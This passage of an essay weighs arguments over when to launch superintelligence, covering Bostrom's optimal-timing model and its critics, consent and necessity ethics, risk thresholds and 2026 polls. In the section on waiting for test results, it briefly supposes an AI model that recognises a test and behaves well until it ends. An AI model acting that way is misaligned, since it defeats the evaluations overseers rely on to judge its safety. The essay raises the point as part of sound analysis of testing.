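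In Bostrom's model, the best wait before launch is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. Starting from a risk of 50%, the best wait is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, 3.9 years if it falls by 50%, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90%. Waiting achieves too little if progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. So, on this model, a lack of progress in alignment research is a reason to launch at once, unless the risk is above 97%. A critic can fairly treat that as a sign that the model leaves something out.

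### Discounting, quality of life and the worse off

Bostrom then relaxes some of his assumptions one at a time, keeping each change as he makes the next. The table shows how long it is best to wait if safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Plus a 3% yearly discount on future life | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
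| Plus life twice as good after success | No wait | 6.7 years |
| Plus diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. It shrinks the value of the centuries that success might bring but barely affects the value of the next few years, so it favours waiting. It can instead favour building sooner if life after success would be much better than life today, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

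If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, people should delay launching AI even if life after success would be infinitely good, because waiting improves their chance of getting it. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula puts the threshold at a risk of about 34%.

The last row accounts for people valuing an extra decade more when they have 30 years to live than when they have 1,390. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this with a concave utility function, which flattens as the years add up. He bases its shape on health economics studies that asked people about lifespans of ordinary length. Nobody knows whether the same curve describes how people would value a thousand years.

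These results are averages, and the best launch date differs from person to person. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and life after success lasts 1,400 years. Under the waiting rule, someone with 5 years left to live should want an immediate launch, and should want one at any risk below 65%. Someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait about four years, until the risk is down to 13%. Poor people also have less to lose and more to gain than people who are comfortable now.

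Many moral philosophers think a benefit matters more if it goes to somebody who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this priority favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick cannot wait for better odds. He rejects the objection that the young have the stronger claim because an early launch might kill them at 20, while a person who dies at 75 has already had a full life. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because illness and loneliness spoil them, and he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. But the patients were trading only their own time, while an early launch would also risk their grandchildren's lives. Bostrom accepts that grandparents may want a delay for this reason, and adds that many grandchildren would want to hurry for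 their grandparents' sake.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the model so far, safety work makes steady progress. Bostrom thinks progress will speed up once researchers have the finished system, because they can test it and use it to help with the research. He therefore distinguishes the years before anyone can build such a system from a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely.

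In one of his eight scenarios, the system is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. If the risk would be 20% today, it is about 12% when the system is ready, and the best pause is 3.6 months, which lowers the risk to 8%. If the risk would be 50% today, the best pause is 1.3 years.

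Bostrom then lets the decision-maker also shorten the five years. With a starting risk of 20%, the best plan is to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. This raises the risk at launch from 8% to about 10% but brings the launch forward by four years. He sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should move quickly until they have the system, then be ready to slow down before releasing it.

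The advice to pause late is plausible, but the lengths of the pauses follow almost directly from the model's assumptions. Many of Bostrom's best pauses last 3.6 months or 1.3 years because he assumes that safety progress slows at those points. If the initial burst of progress lasted three years, the best pauses would often be longer, and nobody can measure its length without a superintelligence to study. The model also assumes that an unreleased system does no harm while researchers study it. Building the system quickly and pausing before release is a good idea only if the developer can contain the system and does pause, and a close rival could leave little time for that.

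A way to slow ageing without superintelligence would also make a much longer wait reasonable. Bostrom gives the example of a 90% fall in the rate of age-related decline within five years, after which it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years. Forum critics complained that he modelled safety progress in great detail but never estimated the chance of such a breakthrough. He replied that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, but that progress had been slow so far. Anyone who wants to save those 170,000 people a day should at least compare the benefits of faster AI with those of more funding for ageing research.

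Bostrom also warns that a badly handled pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Development may move to less scrupulous companies or states, or into military projects if the rules exempt national security. Computer hardware may keep improving during the pause, so that AI makes a dangerous leap when it ends. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a surveillance system that remains after it is no longer needed. A temporary halt could also become permanent if each generation of officials puts off ending it.

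He is most favourable to a leading developer spending some of its lead on precautions, since that kind of pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but carries more of these dangers, and his worry that a pause would become permanent is greatest for a strict international ban. His list is useful to anyone designing a pause, but because he doesn't say how likely any of the failures are, it can't show that pausing is worse than going ahead. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

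### Whether people want what the model maximises

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent. His main complaint is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, which Häggström cares about and which Bostrom himself made central to his earlier work. He also thinks that Bostrom misjudges people who are alive now. If someone asked the average person what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 would be worth accepting for a life of a thousand years, Häggström expects that the answer would be not 95%, or 20%, or even 1%, but an obscenity. (He raises the question of consent as well, which is a separate matter from whether the gamble is a good one.)

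Häggström has no survey to support this guess, but the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that counting healthy years of life leaves these wishes out. This objection works even on the person-affecting view, because the people with these wishes exist. Bostrom accepted that people have such preferences, but said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk, which he had set aside and might never write.

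Other commenters doubted that most people care much about the distant future, and cited falling birth rates and the weak response to climate change. One pointed to work by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues, who asked people to compare a disaster that kills 80% of humanity with one that kills everyone. When given no further information, most participants did not regard extinction as uniquely bad, but most did when told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and very good future. The second result seems more relevant to Bostrom's argument, because he promises such a future.

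Oliver Habryka compared the person-affecting view to that of a sociopath who would kill anyone in his way. He added that it would have favored earlier generations risking everything for a slim chance of immortality. The sociopath comparison is unfair, since the view gives equal weight to everyone alive, and some people hold it because they think helping those who already exist matters more than creating new people. The point about earlier generations is harder to answer. If medieval alchemists had found an elixir with a 5% chance of making everyone immortal and a 95% chance of killing everyone, then under Bostrom's simplest model, they should have released it. If they had, almost certainly nobody alive today would have been born.

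Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that it is the view he would endorse overall. He regards it as one voice in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly where each plausible moral theory has some seats. He also thinks that governments act more on behalf of their living citizens than impartially for everyone who might ever exist. Both replies are reasonable, but the paper is less cautious. It states without qualification that surgery is the right comparison. One version says it is "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, while another calls this only "plausible".

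This is why Häggström accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means promoting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Kulveit predicted that others would quote the paper in this way, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. In *AI #156 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the paper under the heading "A Very Bad Paper" and called it "highly disappointing".

The 97% is the figure most likely to mislead people. It is the risk of everyone dying below which launching raises average life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and it leaves out fairness, the diminishing value of extra years and the option of waiting. One forum critic pointed out that in the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to a certainty that 97% of people die, and asked who would accept the second deal so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered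 that he never meant the 97% as an acceptable risk, and that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers matched. An advocate who quotes the 97% as a risk humanity should take is therefore claiming something Bostrom denies.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom examined the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that the stars within humanity's reach could support so many people that every second of delay in settling space loses at least 100 trillion possible lives. He still concluded that humanity should not hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction wastes all of it.

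If the future could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves the same amount on average. Bostrom therefore wrote that such a cut would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He also said in 2003 that the person-affecting view gives more reason for speed, so the new paper develops part of the old one rather than contradicting it.

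The impersonal view also has a cost of waiting, because something else might destroy civilisation first. Damon Binder modelled this in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). He weighed a state risk, which people face for as long as they remain in their present situation, against a transition risk, which they face once, when they launch superintelligence. Let b be the yearly chance that a nuclear war, an engineered plague or some other disaster permanently ends humanity's prospects. Waiting pays while the yearly fall in p is greater than

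b(1 − p)

This has almost the same form as Bostrom's rule, with the risk to civilisation in place of the death rate of individuals. The best wait is much longer, because a civilisation is much less likely to end in a given year than a person is to die. Suppose the starting risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year. If b is 0.1% (an invented figure), the best wait is 29 years, and the risk at launch is just under 1%. If b is 0.01%, the best wait is 51 years. The person-affecting model gave a best wait of eight months and a risk at launch of almost 19%.

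A supporter of haste can reply that b may be much higher than 0.1%, especially if weaker AI systems help people to make biological weapons. If b were 2.5%, the wait under Binder's rule would be only about five months, shorter than Bostrom's eight, though at that rate humanity would have less than a one in ten chance of surviving the century. A supporter can also reply that the impersonal view has repellent consequences too. It implies that we should let billions of living people die of curable diseases to reduce the risk of extinction by a tiny fraction of a percentage point.

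Most people probably hold something between the two views, and even a small concern for future generations changes the result. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader rebuilt Bostrom's model and asked what would happen if living people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for the sake of everyone who comes later. With a starting risk of 20% falling by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,008 years, instead of 1,120. (The same reader found a misprint in Bostrom's table of waits. For a starting risk of 95% falling by 1% a year, the table gives 14.3 years, but the correct figure is 31.4.)

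The wait can grow so much because, in this model, people alive today lose very little by waiting a few extra years. Waiting five years instead of eight months reduces their life expectancy by about 2% and lowers the risk of catastrophe from 18.6% to 11.8%. So Bostrom's short waits are optimal only by a small margin, and anyone who cares at all about the future beyond their own lifetime has a reason to choose a longer one.

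### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs the wealth AI could create against the risk of human extinction. In his main example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year that people use it. Jones asks how long society should keep using AI if it can stop at any time and keep what it has gained.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Another car or holiday matters less to them, while their lives become more valuable because they enjoy them more. Jones starts from an estimate that people value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. In his model, they should stop using AI when that ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the extinction risk, which here is 10.

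The curvature of the utility function, γ, measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of happiness, however rich they already are. The ratio then takes 40 years to reach 10, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a 33% chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they should stop after about four and a half years, at a 4% risk, and with γ = 3, after about two and a half years, at a 2% risk. Economists often use values between 1 and 3, so a small disagreement about γ can change the recommendation from a gamble that most people would call reckless to a fairly cautious one.

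As Bostrom notes, the tolerable risk rises greatly when Jones assumes that AI also reduces deaths. Extra years of life lose value much more slowly than extra wealth does as people get more of each, so longer lives can justify greater risks than higher incomes can. An advocate who appeals only to economic growth should therefore accept only a small chance of extinction. The high figures for tolerable risk in Bostrom's paper depend on the prospect of much longer lives.

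### Waiting for information before an irreversible step

There is another reason to wait, even if safety work makes no progress. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a developer who wants to flood a valley for a dam. If he waits, he can still build the dam next year, but once he floods the valley he can't restore it. If he expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, he should sometimes wait even when his present estimates, on average, favour building. Economists call this advantage of waiting option value.

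Suppose a developer thinks its AI system has either a 10% or a 70% chance of causing a catastrophe, with each equally likely. Success is worth 100, catastrophe 0, and never launching 50. Launching now is worth the average of 90 and 30, which is 60, so the developer would launch if it had to decide today. But suppose two years of testing would reveal which kind of system it has, and the delay would lower the expected value by 3 points. The developer would then launch the safer system, for 90, or keep the dangerous one switched off, for 50. The average is 70, or 67 after accounting for the delay, so testing first is better than launching now.

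The tests are valuable only because they might change the decision. In Bostrom's simplest model, never launching is worth about 3 on this scale, not 50. The developer would then launch even the dangerous system, because 30 is better than 3. Two years of testing would lose 3 points without changing the decision. People who think life without superintelligence is nearly worthless by comparison will therefore see little point in waiting just to learn whether to launch.

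Tests can still affect when to launch. Bostrom adds them to his model, assuming that developers don't know how dangerous the finished system is. The system is tested each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing the test. After a failure, the developer can keep working. In the scenario with a system five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In some other scenarios it shortens the pause, because good results let the developer launch sooner. Bostrom concludes that a developer should choose a policy that responds to evidence rather than a fixed date.

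Deaths during two years of testing are irreversible too, and a supporter of haste is right to count them. But if the developer waits and finds the system safe, it can still launch it for everyone who remains, whereas launching a dangerous system may kill everyone.

The value of waiting also depends on how good the tests are. In the example, if the tests always passed the safer system but also passed the dangerous one half the time, waiting would still be better, at 62 against 60 for launching now. If they passed the dangerous system three times out of four, waiting would be worth 59.5, slightly less than launching now. An AI model that recognises a test and behaves well until it is over could make the tests that bad, and better tests would then be worth more than a longer wait.

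## Asking who may expose everyone to such odds

A competent adult with a failing heart may choose an operation that could kill him. His surgeon needs his consent however good the odds, because he may refuse even treatment that would save his life. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery can show at most that the operation is worth having. A few developers would be making that choice for eight billion people, and they have asked almost none of them. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he accused the frontier laboratories of "gambling with our lives", as Axios reported. Part of that complaint would hold even if the odds were excellent.

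### Häggström on consent

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi driver who, annoyed that a bridge is opening in front of him, asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and the passengers decline. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to decide in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5. He sees three differences: nobody can reliably calculate the risk from AI, far more is at stake, and the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people he would put at risk. He thinks all three give Altman a stronger duty of restraint. The second is the least convincing, because the possible benefits of AI are also far greater than saving five minutes.

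Häggström wouldn't object to a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of killing him, since he runs greater risks whenever he crosses a street. He is less sure about one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, but he distrusts calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept for the benefits of AI, and has put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

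In medicine, informed consent means that a patient understands the risks, agrees to them and could have refused. Häggström wrote in a 2026 essay that his earlier paper insisted on informed consent, but the paper's position is more qualified. It cites the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's argument that informed consent is poorly suited to large projects. If everyone affected has a veto, hardly any such project can go ahead, and if they don't, the word "consent" is misleading because individuals can't opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In the later essay he asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

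A national vote, a world referendum and the consent of everyone at risk are different demands. Nigerians have no vote in an American election, and no existing institution could hold a world referendum. It is also unclear why a majority could consent for the rest, since if two of the three passengers want to jump the bridge, the third still has a complaint.

### Hansson on when a risk is acceptable

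Hansson has proposed a rule that doesn't depend on a vote. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from the principle that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others. On its own, this would forbid driving, so he allows exceptions when the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. You may drive past my house because I may drive past yours and we are both better off with cars. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), he added that people should have as much influence over the risk as everyone in their position can have without losing the benefits.

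Hansson's rule is stricter than an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits, which allows large gains for some people to outweigh losses for others. It requires the system to benefit each person it exposes to risk. A developer would find that hard to show, since in Bostrom's model someone with five years to live should want a launch years earlier than someone with 60 years left. The exchange of risks isn't mutual either. A farmer in Malawi would run the same risk of extinction as an investor in OpenAI, but he has no shares, almost no influence and no way to impose a comparable risk in return.

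A supporter of going ahead can reply that the system in question is technological progress as a whole. People who never voted on electricity or vaccines have gained from both, and some have died from them. This is a good defence of ordinary AI, and sharing the profits widely would strengthen it. It is a weaker defence of AI that could cause extinction, because a system of shared risks is fair only if those who lose this time can gain next time or receive compensation, and neither would be possible after extinction.

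### Objections to requiring consent

Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that anyone who opposes AI because it raises other people's risk of death is probably a hypocrite, since we all risk running somebody over on the way to work, or catching a disease outdoors that goes on to wipe out humanity. He concludes that imposing a risk can't be wrong in itself, so we have to argue about how large the risk is. Hansson and Häggström would agree that imposing a risk isn't wrong in itself, but the critics have the better case on size. Traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one person in 7,000. Hubinger's 10% risk within a decade is about 1% a year, some 70 times the risk from traffic.

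Governments expose people to danger without asking each of them when they license chemical plants, set speed limits and decide how much to spend on ambulances. But citizens can vote a government out, challenge it in court and sometimes claim compensation, and none of this applies to a company's decision to train a model. A government could lend a company its authority by licensing the project, but that authority wouldn't extend to people in other countries, who would also be in danger. Nuclear weapons are an awkward precedent, since a few states have endangered the whole world with them for decades. Much of the world has objected, and in 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning them.

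The hardest objection is that nobody consented to the deaths that delay allows. A rule that requires permission to act but not to wait favours waiting, perhaps without justification. Many moral philosophers answer that needing help doesn't entitle a person to endanger others. A man who will die without a kidney may not take one from his neighbour. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences will reject that answer, but can still accept a vote, because the old and the sick would be voting too. Dying people are already allowed to try experimental drugs at terrible odds, but not to impose those odds on others.

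Some would replace actual consent with a calculation of what people ought to accept. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what chance of catastrophe a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster economic growth. An answer could give people a reason to agree, but their consent would still be needed, just as surgeons need consent even from patients who have good reason to agree to an operation.

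### Supreme emergency

Someone who accepts that consent matters may still think an emergency suspends the need for it. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that armies must not deliberately kill civilians except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrows from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and of an extraordinary kind, such as the massacre or enslavement of a people, and there must be no other way to prevent it.

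Walzer tests the idea on Britain's bombing of German cities. He thinks the bombing may have been defensible in 1940, when Germany had conquered much of Europe and Britain had no other weapon that could hit back. But he thinks it was no longer defensible once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and a German victory had become unlikely. Most of the civilian victims died after that point.

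A government racing China could claim that it faces a danger of the kind required, since permanent rule by a totalitarian state armed with superintelligence would be a disaster on Walzer's scale, unlike a loss of market share. People disagree about whether the danger is imminent, because forecasts for advanced AI differ by more than twenty years. The last condition is not yet met, because the United States and China have not seriously tried to agree on a halt. If they tried and China refused, an American government would have a stronger case.

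A private company cannot claim Walzer's exception, because he gives it only to political communities acting through their leaders. He denies that individuals may kill innocent people to save themselves.

The cases differ more deeply in what they put at risk. Walzer describes the British decision as a wager of a definite crime against an immeasurable evil. The British could estimate roughly how many people a raid would kill, and they feared something far worse. A developer of superintelligence risks one immeasurable evil to prevent another, and the people it endangers include everyone it hopes to save.

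Supporters can point out that Walzer himself extended the exception to nuclear deterrence. He thought it immoral to threaten millions of civilians with nuclear weapons, but reluctantly accepted deterrence because the nuclear age had made supreme emergency permanent. An AI race might be permanent in the same way. But deterrence is meant to succeed without anyone firing a missile, whereas a developer takes the risk as soon as it builds the system. An emergency that never ends would also suspend the rule permanently, so the rule would no longer constrain anyone.

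### The necessity defence

Criminal law has a narrower exception called necessity, which a lost hiker can plead after breaking into a cabin to survive a blizzard. Developers don't need this defence, because training an AI model is not a crime, but its conditions are still useful because judges have spent centuries assessing people's claims that they had no choice. New York's penal law requires that the threatened injury be imminent, that the situation have arisen "through no fault of the actor", and that avoiding the injury clearly outweigh the harm done. Courts also generally require that there was no reasonable lawful alternative.

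The hiker's danger is imminent because the hiker will freeze tonight. No developer can say when its rival will finish, so the danger it cites is not imminent today, though it might be in the last weeks of a close race.

American judges take a strict view of lawful alternatives when defendants plead necessity. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters who had disrupted a tax office argued that they were trying to stop American support for the war in El Salvador. A federal appeals court refused to let them plead necessity, partly because they could have lobbied Congress. By that standard, a company that wants a slower race but can't persuade the government to impose one has no better excuse than the protesters. The company can answer that lobbying is useless if nobody listens, but the protesters could have said the same. The company also has a lawful alternative that the protesters lacked,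 because it can stop taking part in the race.

Courts are most reluctant to excuse killing. In 1884 two English sailors, Dudley and Stephens, were starving in a lifeboat with a sick cabin boy, Richard Parker. They killed and ate him, and a passing ship rescued the survivors four days later. The court convicted them of murder. "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" asked Lord Coleridge, who noted that they had chosen the weakest person on board. (The Crown reduced the death sentence to six months in prison.)

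More than a century later, an English court did allow an operation that was certain to kill one of the patients. Without surgery, conjoined twins known as Jodie and Mary would both die within months, because Mary's heart and lungs didn't work and Jodie's were keeping both alive. Separation would kill Mary at once but probably save Jodie. Their parents refused permission. In 2000 the Court of Appeal authorised the operation, which Jodie survived and Mary did not. One of the judges, Lord Justice Brooke, relied on necessity.

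This is the best legal precedent for the surgery comparison, and it shows how many conditions the comparison has to meet. The doctors knew what would happen without the operation and roughly when, whereas frontier developers are guessing. Mary would have died soon in either case, so for her the operation was scarcely worse than no operation. Most of the people the developers endanger would otherwise have lived for decades. The doctors also went to a court first, and no court has authorised the developers' attempt. Whether the benefit of that attempt outweighs the harm is disputed, but nobody can say it *clearly* does when estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 80.

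The condition about fault is the most awkward for the industry. Someone who helped to create a danger usually had an earlier chance to avoid it. If courts ignored fault, people could also start an emergency and then claim the right to resolve it. AI companies fear a race that each of them speeds up. A latecomer such as Anthropic can say that the race already existed when it joined, which reduces its blame but doesn't remove it.

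The legal scholar Paul Robinson has questioned this condition. Suppose a man carelessly starts a fire that threatens a town, and the only way to stop it is to burn a farmer's field as a firebreak. It would be absurd to tell him to let the town burn because the fire is his fault. Robinson's solution is to treat burning the field as justified but punish the man for starting the fire. By the same reasoning, an AI company's past recklessness can't settle what it should do now. But the company would still owe the public something for having joined the race, and it would have little claim to admiration for containing a danger it helped create.

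### Research on patients who cannot consent

Emergency medicine comes closest to a system for experimenting on people without their permission. Since 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed trials on patients who are unconscious or otherwise unable to consent, under strict conditions. The patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. The trial must offer them a prospect of direct benefit at a reasonable risk. Treatment must be so urgent that there is no time to find someone who can consent for them, and researchers must have no practical way of running the trial on patients who can consent themselves.

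Researchers must also consult the communities where the trial will take place, publish its plans and risks beforehand and its results afterwards, and appoint an independent committee to monitor the data. An ethics board has to approve all of this. The board can change or reject a trial after hearing what people say, but the community has no veto.

A trial of the blood substitute PolyHeme shows how emergency research without consent works and how it can go wrong. Between 2003 and 2006, ambulance crews gave PolyHeme to injured patients who were losing blood, while a control group received salt water on the way to hospital. Residents could refuse to take part by wearing a wristband. Critics complained that patients stayed on PolyHeme in hospital, where real blood was available, so the lack of an alternative no longer justified the experiment. Of about 700 patients, 13.4% of the PolyHeme group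 died within 30 days, against 9.6% of the control group. The difference could have been chance, but the FDA did not approve the product.

Frontier developers meet one of these conditions better than the doctors did, because nobody can test superintelligence on volunteers alone. Whether humanity has a life-threatening condition is disputed, since Bostrom counts ordinary mortality and most people would not. People also dispute how large the benefit would be and whether the risk is reasonable. Developers clearly fail the condition that consent be impossible to obtain, because people are conscious and there are years in which to consult them. Consultation and independent monitoring also matter more here than in an ambulance, because someone who refused could not opt out by wearing a wristband.

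### Gardiner on arming the future

Climate scientists have already had an argument much like the one over AI. Geoengineering is the deliberate alteration of the climate on a large scale, for instance by spraying sulphur particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, called for research on this because governments had made so little progress in cutting emissions. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2010 with an essay called *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*

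Gardiner first sets out the argument for geoengineering research that he means to criticise. Cutting emissions would be by far the best policy, but governments are not doing it and probably won't. One day people may have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering, which would also be bad, but less so. They can't choose geoengineering unless somebody does the research first, so the research should start now. Scott Alexander's case for his Plan C has much the same structure, with a global pause as the best policy and a careful race as the fallback.

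The first objection is to the premise that the best policy will fail. The people who present this as an unfortunate fact belong to the generation causing the failure. Gardiner calls it moral corruption when an argument appeals to us because it lets us put off what we ought to do while seeming to show concern for those who will suffer. When the head of an AI company says that a pause is infeasible, his company is part of the obstacle he is describing.

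Gardiner also denies that geoengineering is the only way to prepare. If we expect to leave our descendants in an emergency, we could put far more money into clean energy, or set up a fund for the people whose homes will flood. Those who create an emergency owe its victims more than a dangerous tool for coping with it. For AI, the equivalent ways to prepare would include defences against a rival's systems, research on verifying a treaty, and medical research that doesn't depend on superintelligence.

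Gardiner's last point is that a choice can be right and still leave a stain. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, an SS doctor at Auschwitz forces a mother to decide which of her two children will live. Saving one may be the lesser evil, but it ruins her life, and any description of her predicament would be incomplete without the doctor. Gardiner thinks that comparing two evils leaves out how people came to face them and who is responsible.

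Supporters of geoengineering research have a strong reply. The people most exposed to heat and flooding tend to be poor and did little to cause climate change. Joshua Horton and David Keith argued in 2016 that rich countries owe it to them to study anything that might reduce the harm, and it would be odd for those countries to withhold help because they are to blame. Gardiner doesn't rule out research altogether, but he denies that the lesser-evil argument is enough to justify it. Still, his critics are right that a tool can be useful even if the motives behind it are bad, and a patient with cancer may say the same about AI.

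Geoengineering is safer to study than AI, because scientists can use computer models and releases of sulphur particles too small to change the climate. AI developers say they must build systems near the frontier to learn how to control them, so their research brings the danger closer. Yet geoengineers have faced stricter limits. In 2021, Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight over northern Sweden to test equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted the Saami. The project's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight, and Harvard abandoned the experiment in 2024.

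### Limits on the chance of catastrophe

Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether an atomic explosion might destroy the world. Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and spread the reaction around the planet. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this wouldn't happen. In a later report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller calculated that at every temperature the hot gas would lose more energy as radiation than the reactions would release, so the reactions would die out.

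Häggström points to the report's last sentence, which says the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments make further work "highly desirable". He presents the Trinity test of July 1945 as having gone ahead despite this doubt, and finds OpenAI's report on GPT-4 eerily similar. OpenAI wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources on its own, and added that further research was needed. But the physicists' report is dated 1946, so although they had made calculations before the test, its last sentence can't show what they told the people in charge beforehand.

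The sources also conflict on how much risk Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have accepted. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), he writes that the bombs must never be made without a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea, but he gives no number. The number comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him for a magazine in 1959. She reported that he would have stopped if the chance was more than about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Bethe later denied there had been any such probability, because the physics ruled the disaster out. By 2025 The Guardian was giving the figure as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

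So the famous threshold is poor evidence of what anyone decided during the war. Compton's version is stricter than Buck's, and both set the limit far below the risks AI developers discuss. Aaronson's 2% is almost 7,000 times three in a million.

Modern regulators use numbers to judge such risks. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the yearly chance of an accident at a nuclear site that kills 100 or more people to be below 1 in 100,000, and aims for 1 in 10 million. These are targets for inspectors, and operators must reduce the risk further wherever that is reasonably practicable. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable". In practice this means a chance of about one in a billion for each hour of flight, or one failure in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

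Hubinger's estimate of about 1% a year is 1,000 times the nuclear regulator's upper target, and it is for the death of everyone rather than 100 people. The comparison isn't exact, because his estimate covers all the world's developers while the target covers one site. His estimate is also a guess, whereas nuclear engineers can test pumps and valves and combine the results. If a regulator demanded odds of one in a million from AI companies today, nobody could check the number they gave.

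Partly for this reason, developers mostly use capability thresholds, which commit them to extra precautions when a model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as help make a biological weapon (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). These thresholds are easier to test, but they leave the acceptable chance of catastrophe unstated, so outsiders can't object to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave at least one provider 0% both for stating how much risk it tolerates and for consulting the public or regulators about it. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) questioned 166 experts because it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

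### What the public says it wants

Pollsters asked Americans about AI repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. One of the most informative questions, in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), offered four options for the pace of development. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the answers in full. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers one that Public First conducted for Politico. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion.

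| Pollster, 2026 | Sample | Question | Answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | US adults | What should US companies do about powerful AI? | 30% stop until its safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down; 14% keep the current pace; 5% speed up | El Balad |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | 1,277 US adults | Which matters more for the US? | 73% safe and responsible development; 23% staying ahead | The Straits Times |
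| Public First for Politico, September | 2,064 US adults | Pause AI development to reduce the risks, or continue? | 48% pause; 31% continue; 22% don't know | The Blaze |
| Bryson Gillette, September | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose it | Mousicos |

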